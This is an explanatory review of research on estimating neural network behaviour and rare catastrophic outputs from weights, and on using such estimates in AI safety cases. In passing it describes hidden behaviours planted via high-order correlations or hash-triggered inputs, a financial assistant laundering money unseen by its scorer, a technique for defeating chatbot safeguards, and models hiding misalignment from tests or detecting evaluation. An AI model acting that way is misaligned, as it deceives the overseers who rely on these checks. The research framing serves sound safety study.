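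The last large gain in accuracy came from a pattern that nobody has explained. The method needs certain information about fourth cumulants, which takes a lot of computation to obtain. 504aldo noticed that, for different units, this information was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Using these constants instead of the full calculation halved the error without adding computation. Another entrant looked for the same pattern in their own method and found it almost exact in the first layer but nearly absent by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that they had measured different quantities, and that the improvement in the final error was real regardless.

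The constants came from fitting eight sample networks, so this part of the estimate assumes that other networks resemble those eight. This assumption is inductive, although the rest of the method is deductive. It is safe in the contest, where one random generator produces all the networks, but the fit gives no reason to expect the same constants in networks from other sources.

### The matching sampling principle

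The matching sampling principle is the centre's wider conjecture about mechanistic estimates. As Neyman and colleagues state it, every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than the weights themselves. Given the weights, the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator must take no more time than 1/ε² runs of the network, and its expected squared error must be no larger than that of averaging that many random runs. The estimator must also be mechanistic, in the centre's informal sense.

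This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The full version therefore adds a second input, the context, which varies at random and is not known when the explanation is written. The estimator has to do as well as sampling on average over contexts. In the random-network problem, all the weights count as context, which leaves no parameters to explain, so the explanation is empty.

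To see why a mechanistic estimate might keep up with sampling, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 samples. If a correlation between parts of the circuit causes the difference, the explanation can include it. Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation is then that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator checks the 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it treats the rest as evenly split, and its error is only somewhat smaller than that of sampling. This is why the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. Neyman and colleagues expect much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to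 exploit.

The principle is that a good explanation exists, but a safety argument can use that explanation only if somebody can find it. A second version of the conjecture is therefore that a program monitoring the training can build the explanation as training proceeds, with about the same resources as the training itself. The principle also doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation. Neyman and colleagues consider this acceptable because the second version guarantees accuracy on average over training runs, but anyone using such an estimate would be relying on the program that wrote the explanation.

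The centre also hoped to prove a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the cumulative squared error finite. Sampling does not, because its squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Such an estimator would therefore be faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the conjecture holds for several problems but is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. The matching sampling principle itself remains open.

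### Half-spaces, random formulas and permanents

Evidence for the principle also comes from random problems with no neural network, or with only a single layer. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers the chance that a random input meets all of k randomly chosen conditions.

In the half-space problem, each of the k conditions is that the input lies on one side of a random plane through the origin. The probability that they all hold is the probability that all k units in one layer are active together. Each condition holds half the time, so the estimate is 2^−k if they are treated as independent. For two units whose sums have a correlation of 1/2, like those in the three-unit network, the true probability is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

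Another problem is to count the solutions of a random 3-SAT formula. Each condition excludes one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so if the conditions were independent, a fraction (7/8)^k of all assignments would satisfy k conditions. This is correct on average over random formulas, but a particular formula can have more or fewer solutions because its conditions share variables. The third problem is to find the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, which is the number of ways to pick one 1 from every row without using any column twice.

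The centre's method adds the conditions one at a time. After each one, a formula describes approximately which inputs have met every condition so far, and the method simplifies this formula to stop it growing too long. It keeps the parts that will matter most when the remaining conditions are added. The distribution that the conditions come from is known, so the method can calculate which parts those are on average.

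This matches or beats sampling up to logarithmic factors for half-spaces and 3-SAT, but is still further behind for permanents. If the grid contains random +1s and −1s instead of 0s and 1s, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are then uncorrelated.

### Why random weights are the easiest case

Random weights are the most favourable case because they are drawn independently, as the method assumes. They are therefore very unlikely to align with one another or with the patterns in earlier layers. The correlations that remain come from how the layers connect, and covariances and low-order cumulants capture most of them. This allowed Wu and colleagues to prove how fast the leftover errors shrink. Nobody can do this for primes or for separately written programs, whose independence is only a hypothesis.

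The example with 100 pairs of units shows how training could change this. Suppose the pairs are all identical instead of independent, and the third unit gives each a weight of 1/100. Covariance propagation can still find the correct variance, 0.391. But the sum is now the same as in the original three-unit network, so the estimate is again 0.249 when the true average is 0.199, and making the layer 100 times wider hasn't reduced the error.

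Tracking a few more cumulants would not always help. For example, suppose nine values are independently +1 or −1 at random, and a tenth is equal to their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, so every joint cumulant of two to nine different values is zero, but the product of all ten is always 1. A random network is very unlikely to contain such an arrangement, but training could produce one if it were useful, and someone could create one to hide a behaviour. As the Alignment Research Center acknowledges, specific high-order relations can become much more important in a trained network, and the estimator would need advice on which ones to track.

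A network's outputs may be hard to estimate even if its weights are random. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at every step, and with enough steps they can carry out any computation. Neyman and colleagues expect the outputs of random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than those of random multilayer perceptrons, because reusing the weights makes interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance.

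## Explaining small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction that would eventually cover every trained network. Trained networks are harder to explain because training can create relations among the weights that the presumption of independence leaves out. Several groups have looked for such relations in networks small enough to analyze in detail, where the true answer is also easy to measure. Progress has been slow, as researchers can fully explain a trained network with ten weights, but nobody has fully explained one with 432.

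### Proofs about 151 small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models) to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has 8,320 weights, and they differ only in the random numbers that training started from. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers, so every one can be checked. On average, the networks get 99.92% of them right.

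All 151 networks work in much the same way. A transformer divides its attention among the items in its input and combines information from them in proportion to the attention each gets. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then copy what they attend to. In the list 10, 12, 7, 11, 12 gets about 73% of the attention, so the output is 12.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. A computer carries out most of each proof, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They tried 102 strategies, of which these are a few:

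| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with further shortcuts | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It uses the fact that the network adds up contributions from the numbers in the list, weighted by attention. Gross and colleagues show that, as a result, if the network is right about certain lists, it must also be right about others. For example, it must be right about 12, 50, 7, 30 if it is right about every list that ends in 30 and otherwise contains only 50, 30 and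 copies of 12, and every such list with 7 in place of 12. So the proof only needs to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64³ combinations.

The shorter proofs can't go through all of these combinations, so they look at two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third. Suppose one part of the network adds y to the score of the right answer and another subtracts y, where y depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But if we bound the two parts separately, the first is at least 0 and the second at least −10, so we can only conclude that the total is at least −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at the same time. When Gross and colleagues noticed that two parts shared a term like this, they moved it from one part to the other before taking the minimum. This raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

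They could do this only because they knew of the shared term. Other errors have no pattern to exploit. The network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. In the product, one pattern (larger numbers get more attention) is about 600 times as strong as the next, so that pattern alone approximates the product with little error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would take less arithmetic, but the four errors would then combine. A bound on accuracy would have to assume the worst possible combination, which is orders of magnitude worse than the actual one, so the bound would be useless.

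The inner dimensions of the matrix product are all 32, so each entry is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the terms are errors of +1 or −1 with no pattern, the sum typically has a magnitude of about √32,768, or 181. A proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign, which gives a bound of 32,768. The presumption of independence gives 181 immediately, which is about right if the errors have no pattern. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and they suggest heuristic estimates as a possible workaround.

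The tightness of a bound also indicates how accurately the proof's explanation describes the network. Among proofs of similar length that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose scores were closer to a single pattern.

### A heuristic estimate of the same behaviour

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) estimates the accuracy of a similar transformer without assuming the worst case. The transformer finds the largest of ten different numbers between 1 and 64. There are about 5 × 10^17 possible lists, too many to check individually.

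The method takes each possible largest number in turn and computes the distribution of the attention scores when that number is the answer. This step is nearly exact. Wu then treats the scores of the ten items as independent, and later does the same for the terms that add up to each output. To keep the calculation small, the method stores each distribution as ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To add two independent quantities, it computes all 100 sums of one value from each, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten. The estimate takes about three seconds on an ordinary computer.

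Wu measures accuracy as the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. The estimate was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. The estimate came with no guarantee, but it was far closer to the true value than any of the short proofs were for the networks they covered.

The agreement is less impressive if we look at failures. The estimated probability of a wrong answer is 0.00008 and the true one is about 0.00010, so the estimate is roughly a fifth too low. Wu also created 100 damaged versions of the network by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates broadly followed the true accuracies but were 2.5 percentage points too high on average, and overestimating accuracy is the wrong direction of error for a safety estimate. At least part of the error comes from storing only ten values, because storing more consistently lowered the estimate. Wu did not use these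 results to adjust the method, so tuning is unlikely to explain the agreement.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate can also be accurate because someone has built the answer into it. Alignment Research Center therefore proposes to score explanations by surprise accounting, which charges for every coincidence. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The total surprise of a fact is

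surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, or the times something in it "just worked out" for no apparent reason. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the second term corresponds to the gap between the bound and the truth. A good explanation has a low total across the two terms.

The published example is a circuit with eight inputs, each true or false. Each half of the circuit combines the inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates in between, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

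| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs could equally have been FALSE, so specifying each one takes one bit. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND also takes one bit. An OR of two independent fair bits is TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output then takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

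The NOT gates follow a pattern as well. There are 15 places in the top half where a NOT gate could be, and each has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight places next to the inputs, exactly one of the two has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, with a correlation of −1/8. The chance that both are false falls from 1/4 to 7/32, so the chance that the circuit outputs TRUE rises to 78.1%.

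Finally, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. This takes seven more bits and is enough to prove that one of the two halves must be true. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half.

We can also tell that this explanation of the circuit is complete. The designer made the top half at random, copied it with every gate reversed, and joined the halves with an OR. If coin tosses had chosen the gates instead, 15 NOT gates, seven other gates and the final OR would all have had to come out right, which is 23 coincidences. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that went into the object. For a trained network, that amount is at most the number of bits in its weights. If a network has only memorised a list of facts, the best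 explanation may be the list itself.

The centre hopes to find explanations of large networks automatically, by starting with a general form and gradually adjusting it to lower the total. The circuit shows one way this could fail. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final explanation, but adding it alone lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, so a search for quick improvements might well have missed it.

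### Three recurrent networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Explained? | Estimate compared with sampling |
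|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | yes | far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less | about as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partly | none that competes |

The smallest network reads two numbers, x and then y, and must output which is smaller. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which shows how the network can work. It has two units. After the first number, they hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. After the second number, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). Only one of these can be positive, and which one is positive shows which number is smaller.

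The trained version does this approximately. Its two outputs differ by ax − by, where a and b are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions it only matters which of a and b is larger. In the other two, the answer is right if a and b are equal, and in the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer slightly to one side of the line x = y, at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs are normally distributed, so all directions from the origin are equally likely. The network is wrong in two thin slivers, one at each end of the line, and the error rate is

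2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This estimate agrees closely with the measured rate and took only a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. The explanation also does well in surprise accounting. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits, the four easy regions add one bit each, and the two close matches between a and b add about 11 bits each, for a total of about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about that much selection, mostly to make a and b match.

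Going through the regions one by one quickly becomes impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC found approximate symmetries that let one calculation cover several regions. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC also used what it had learned to build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

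### Why the network with 432 weights resisted

The largest of these networks has 16 units and reads a list of ten numbers, one at a time. Each unit can be on or off at each step, which allows up to 2^160 combinations over the whole list. Many can't occur, but there are still far too many to go through.

ARC instead looked for units with a recognisable job, and found some. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. One stores the previous maximum, and the other stores how much the latest number exceeded it by, or zero if it did not. If the maximum was 4 and the next number is 6, they hold 4 and 2. At the following step, the first unit adds these to get 6.

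Three other units subtract the latest number from a maximum. One uses the largest number so far, and the other two leave one particular earlier position out of the maximum. Maxima with a position left out are useful for this task because they show where the largest number is and how large the second-largest is. In the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum is still 9 without the 3 or the 5, but it falls to 5 without the 9. ARC built a network by hand that uses this idea for all ten positions and gets 99% right, though it needs 22 units.

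The trained network has only 16 units, so it can't be doing exactly the same thing as the hand-built version. The five units that ARC identified have few strong connections. Most of the other 11 connect densely to one another, and nobody has matched them to parts of the hand-built version. Even the descriptions of the five are approximate, and ARC has no way to work out how the errors add up. ARC understands part of the network but can't use that understanding to estimate the accuracy well, which is what it means by an explanation.

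Sampling is hard to match on this network because it needs so little computation. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so ten thousand runs take under 30 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs estimate the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough, and has set the problem as an open challenge. An estimate for one network could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

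The difficulty comes partly from the recurrent network applying its weights ten times in a row, because each pass adds new errors to the old ones. The number of weights alone does not account for it, since the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have nearly 20 times as many but pass the input through a single attention step.

Some readers started on the challenge as soon as ARC published it. One of them, Keane, sorted the units into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and confirmed that one unit does little more than compare each new number with the largest so far. The network becomes linear, and much easier to analyse, once the units that are on at each step are known. Keane used this too, but found the on–off patterns by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for this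 network that matches sampling.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason for ARC's strict standard, though most people would count the description of those five units as an explanation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and with that many tests some locations will appear to respond by chance.

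Something similar happens with neural networks. Several teams have applied common interpretation methods to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still got plausible explanations. These methods include maps of which parts of an image influenced a decision, searches for meaningful features inside a network, and searches for the circuit that carries out a task. In the paper's own demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. A simple classifier given only the model's internal numbers could then tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Those numbers depend on the words in the review even without training, so the classifier could learn to recognise opinions from them although the model had not.

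The paper recommends applying the same method to copies of the network with random weights and believing a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. Twenty copies can be enough, because the chance that the trained network scores higher than all of them by luck is at most 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% limit.

Even for a trained network, several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. The paper calls this deeper problem non-identifiability, and random copies don't solve it. Networks often contain more than one mechanism that could produce a behaviour, so someone who switches off one may see no change and wrongly conclude that it does nothing. Searches through all possible explanations of very small networks have found many that contradict each other.

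Some of the work on small networks is fairly well protected against the salmon's problem. In Gross and colleagues' task of finding the largest number, a random network would be right about one time in 64, and no valid proof could show that it was more accurate than it is. Wu's estimate of 0.99992 would be weak evidence by itself, since a formula that always gave a number close to 1 would have done as well. The 100 damaged networks are a better test, because their accuracies vary and the estimates could have failed to match them.

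Non-identifiability is harder to avoid. Two explanations that agree on the tested inputs may predict different behaviour on unfamiliar ones. The choice between them may not matter for estimating accuracy on familiar inputs, where any explanation that gives the right number is enough. Neyman and colleagues don't even require that people can understand the explanation, as long as an algorithm can use it.

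### Rare outputs of small language models

Estimates of rare behaviour can be tested strictly when the true rates are measurable. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up such a test for language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code and English words in random order, and drew each token independently. The models always output the token with the highest score, and the task was to estimate how often this would be a particular token.

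To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs of each kind. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could run the model only 2^16 = 65,536 times. In that many runs, plain sampling will usually not produce the token even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose one input in a million produces a certain token. If we make those inputs 10,000 times as likely, about one run in 100 will produce the token. We then count each occurrence as 1/10,000, so the average is still one in a million. In general, if an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, each occurrence counts as p(x)/q(x).

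The hard part is choosing q. The first method measures how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. It treats the positions as independent, so it misses cases where, say, the last two tokens have to match. The second moves from one input to another by changing one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted the second method from a technique for finding prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards.

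The remaining two methods, both forms of activation extrapolation, use the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs to extrapolate to extreme values that did not occur. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score is normally distributed. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. From 65,536 real inputs it can make 65,536² (about 4.3 billion) artificial combinations, the same as the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used to measure the true rates.

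Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal approximation. The normal approximation was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The importance-sampling method that treats positions as independent did better than the random walk on the smaller models. The random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

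The importance sampling method that did best on small models and quadratic logit decomposition both presume independence. Importance sampling uses the presumption only to choose which inputs to try. If it is wrong, the method wastes runs on unhelpful inputs, but the correction by p(x)/q(x) still makes the estimate right on average. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the presumption to calculate the estimate itself and has no step that corrects the resulting error.

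A made-up case shows how that error can arise. Suppose the first part of the internal numbers greatly raises the target token's score on one input in 1,000. On exactly those inputs, the second part is also extreme, half the time in one direction and half in the other, so the two parts are uncorrelated. Either extreme gives some competing token a higher score than the target, which therefore never ranks first. But recombination pairs the strong first part with ordinary second parts from other inputs, and estimates that the target ranks first on about one input in 1,000. The internal numbers of real language models do include a few very extreme values.

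Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. If a model behaved badly only on inputs with a certain cryptographic hash, no search would find one. Someone who knew how the model worked could still estimate how often it behaved badly by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton give an example of this kind to explain why they remain interested in extrapolation, even though it performed worse than importance sampling.

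### What has replaced these results

The ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. That is reasonable for safety, but the score is infinite when an estimate is zero, as many were. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the true probabilities, which would make the estimates unnecessary.

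Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and they did not adjust the estimates. Importance sampling often failed on the rarest tokens, estimating their probability as exactly zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but it overestimated more as tokens became rarer.

They also introduced a method that splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with a large set of artificial internal states and discards those with the lowest scores for the target. It then copies the remaining states, randomly changes the copies without letting their scores fall below the new minimum, and repeats. If half of the states survive each round, those that survive 30 rounds represent an event with a probability of 2^−30, or about one in a billion.

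The new method is less biased than quadratic logit decomposition. With a score that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. With a score that penalizes underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors are mostly overestimates, which are safer. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition despite its greater bias.

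Parulekar and Liu's method still relies on the presumption of independence. It needs a model of which internal states are likely, and the default model treats the coordinates as independent. This model allows more extreme values than a normal distribution does, which made a large difference in their tests. But it can miss extreme values that occur together, and the estimates were far too low for some tokens, especially with hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced these failures to extreme values that the model did not describe well. The advantage over the older method is that the assumption is explicit, so other researchers can test and replace it.

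The true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the measured rate is typically off by about half. This error is small compared with those of the methods, but it is too large for anyone to use this benchmark to confirm a very accurate estimate of such a small probability.

Other researchers have studied more realistic failures. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Rico Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They push the model's internal numbers towards harmful answers, sample from the altered model and reweight the results. This method applies importance sampling to whole answers instead of single tokens, and it needs far fewer samples than plain sampling.

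According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the project, ARC moved on to simpler networks with random weights. The method that Wu and colleagues later developed for those networks partly resembles activation extrapolation, but it deduces the distribution of internal numbers from the weights instead of fitting it to samples. Nobody has shown that this works for a trained language model. Even the methods that use samples have been tested this way only on models with at most four layers, where the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens and a single token counted as the dangerous event.

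## The proposal to use estimated catastrophe rates as safety evidence

Researchers have so far estimated the probabilities of rare outputs only for small language models, but the Alignment Research Center wants to do it for the most powerful ones. In June 2026 Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center described how the centre hopes to get there:

1. A program monitors the model's training and detects structure as training adds it to the weights.
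2. The program turns this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which would otherwise presume independence.
3. Given the advice and a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator calculates the probability of a catastrophic output.
4. The developers train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

### How the plan would work

The word "catastrophic" needs a definition that a computer can apply. Neyman and colleagues suppose that developers build a catastrophe detector C, which reads an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The detector could be a group of AI models that investigate each output at length. If M is the model and x a random input, the quantity to estimate is

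E[C(M(x))].

Training then uses one process to search for kinds of input that make this number as large as possible, and another to adjust the model to make it as small as possible.

Sampling is far too slow to guide training when catastrophes are rare. Suppose a small change to the weights would halve the rate from two in a billion to one in a billion. Telling the two versions apart with reasonable confidence would take about 12 billion runs of each, and training consists of many small changes. An estimate calculated from the weights could show the improvement even if nobody had ever seen the model do anything catastrophic.

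The centre hopes that a search running alongside training can explain the model's behaviour using a modest share of the computing budget. David Matolcsi worked at the centre from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the plan. He points out that a company may train a new model on top of one it built years earlier, with no record of how the older model's structure arose. He thinks the company might then have to start from scratch.

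Winer lists much else that is missing, including estimators for many more kinds of network and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which developers know only as a huge collection of examples. The list also includes a mathematically defined measure of how good an output is, even one too slow to use in practice.

The proposal can also include mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model does well for the usual reasons. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* describes how a heuristic estimator could do this. Suppose a set of arguments explains that a financial assistant scores well in training because it makes good investments. In use, the assistant produces another excellent result, but the estimator, given only those arguments, predicts a poor one. The assistant must then have succeeded in some other way, such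 as by laundering money without the scoring system detecting it.

### Where the estimate would enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a widely used model, the main claim might be that a year of use will very probably not cause a catastrophe. The centre's estimate would support one step, that the detector would rarely return 1 on the expected inputs. Other evidence would have to show that the detector returns 1 when there is a catastrophe, that real inputs resemble the expected ones, and that the estimate accounts for everything important.

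A model used 2.5 billion times a day is used about 9 × 10^11 times a year. If the estimated catastrophe rate is 10^−15 per use, the expected number of catastrophes in a year is about 0.001. But if a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model would cause some kind of catastrophe that the detector misses, the risk by that reviewer's reckoning is about 5%, and lowering the estimated rate to 10^−20 would make almost no difference.

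Companies already make similar arguments, though without calculated rates. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes Anthropic's 2025 pilot report as the first thing like a safety case from a model developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and attaches phrases such as "unlikely" to many of them. One claim is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic knowing. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, training processes designed to go wrong, the training of the current models, and tests of the current models' alignment. Anthropic rates such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone. Together, the arguments justify "very unlikely" only to the extent that they don't share a weakness.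 For example, if a current model could hide its misalignment from the tests, earlier models might have done so too.

A mechanistic estimate would be most useful for assessing another claim in the report, that little harm will come from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may notice more often than it believes that they are being evaluated. Both problems affect any method that infers a model's future behaviour from its behaviour in tests, but an estimate deduced from the weights would avoid them if it worked.

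According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. METR, an AI evaluator that began as part of the Alignment Research Center, reviewed this conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also judged that Anthropic's report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

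The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Their main reason for agreeing will get weaker as models become more capable. A safety case for a more capable model will need better evidence about what the model is disposed to do, and current methods don't provide it.

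### The no-coincidence principle

The centre's plan assumes that a network's behaviour has an explanation. This belief comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, the excess would be about 33 times the typical random fluctuation, and mathematicians would be sure that something was causing it.

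A trained network is also a kind of coincidence, since it does its task far better than a network with random weights would. Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so the centre looked for a precise version. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) states one about reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output.

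Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n. The chance that none does is

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10 this is already about 10^−445. Some circuits do have the property, though. The simplest one flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some such structure, and that it is possible to point it out briefly. Precisely, there is an algorithm V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), and meets two conditions:

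- For every reversible circuit C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no π for which V accepts.

A random circuit here has n² layers of gates. Each gate acts on three bits and applies a rule chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible ones.

The advice π is in effect a heuristic argument, and V checks it. V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n separate cases matter, each with a 2^−n chance of violating P, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and unless it can distinguish them from the rest, it will also accept the 63% that don't. The conjecture allows this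 because such circuits make up a tiny fraction of random ones. If it required V to reject every circuit that lacks the property, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

The centre arrived at this property after two failed attempts. The first, about circuits that output 1 on every input, failed because V could check for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Running the circuit on random inputs doesn't help with property P. For n = 100, a typical circuit has about 2^100 inputs that violate the property, but that is only one in every 2^100 of the inputs to check.

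There is some evidence for the conjecture, but not much. Neyman reports that, in experiments, the small reversible circuits with the property had very obvious structure. Hilton describes a simpler version of the conjecture, about networks with surprisingly many triangles. That version turned out to be true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

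### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with wide neural networks that have random weights. For this they need networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly unrelated, which rules out the common ReLU function. Suppose two inputs produce uncorrelated sums z₁ and z₂ at some layer. After an activation function σ and another layer of random weights, the correlation is

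(E[σ(z)])² / E[σ(z)²].

For ReLU, this correlation is 0.399²/0.5 ≈ 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after another layer and 0.60 after the next, and approaches 1 in a deep network. The correlation stays at zero only if σ averages to zero, as tanh does and as ReLU does after subtracting 0.399. Dunbar and Aaronson show that for such functions any initial correlation also approaches zero as the network gets deeper, unless one input is a multiple of the other.

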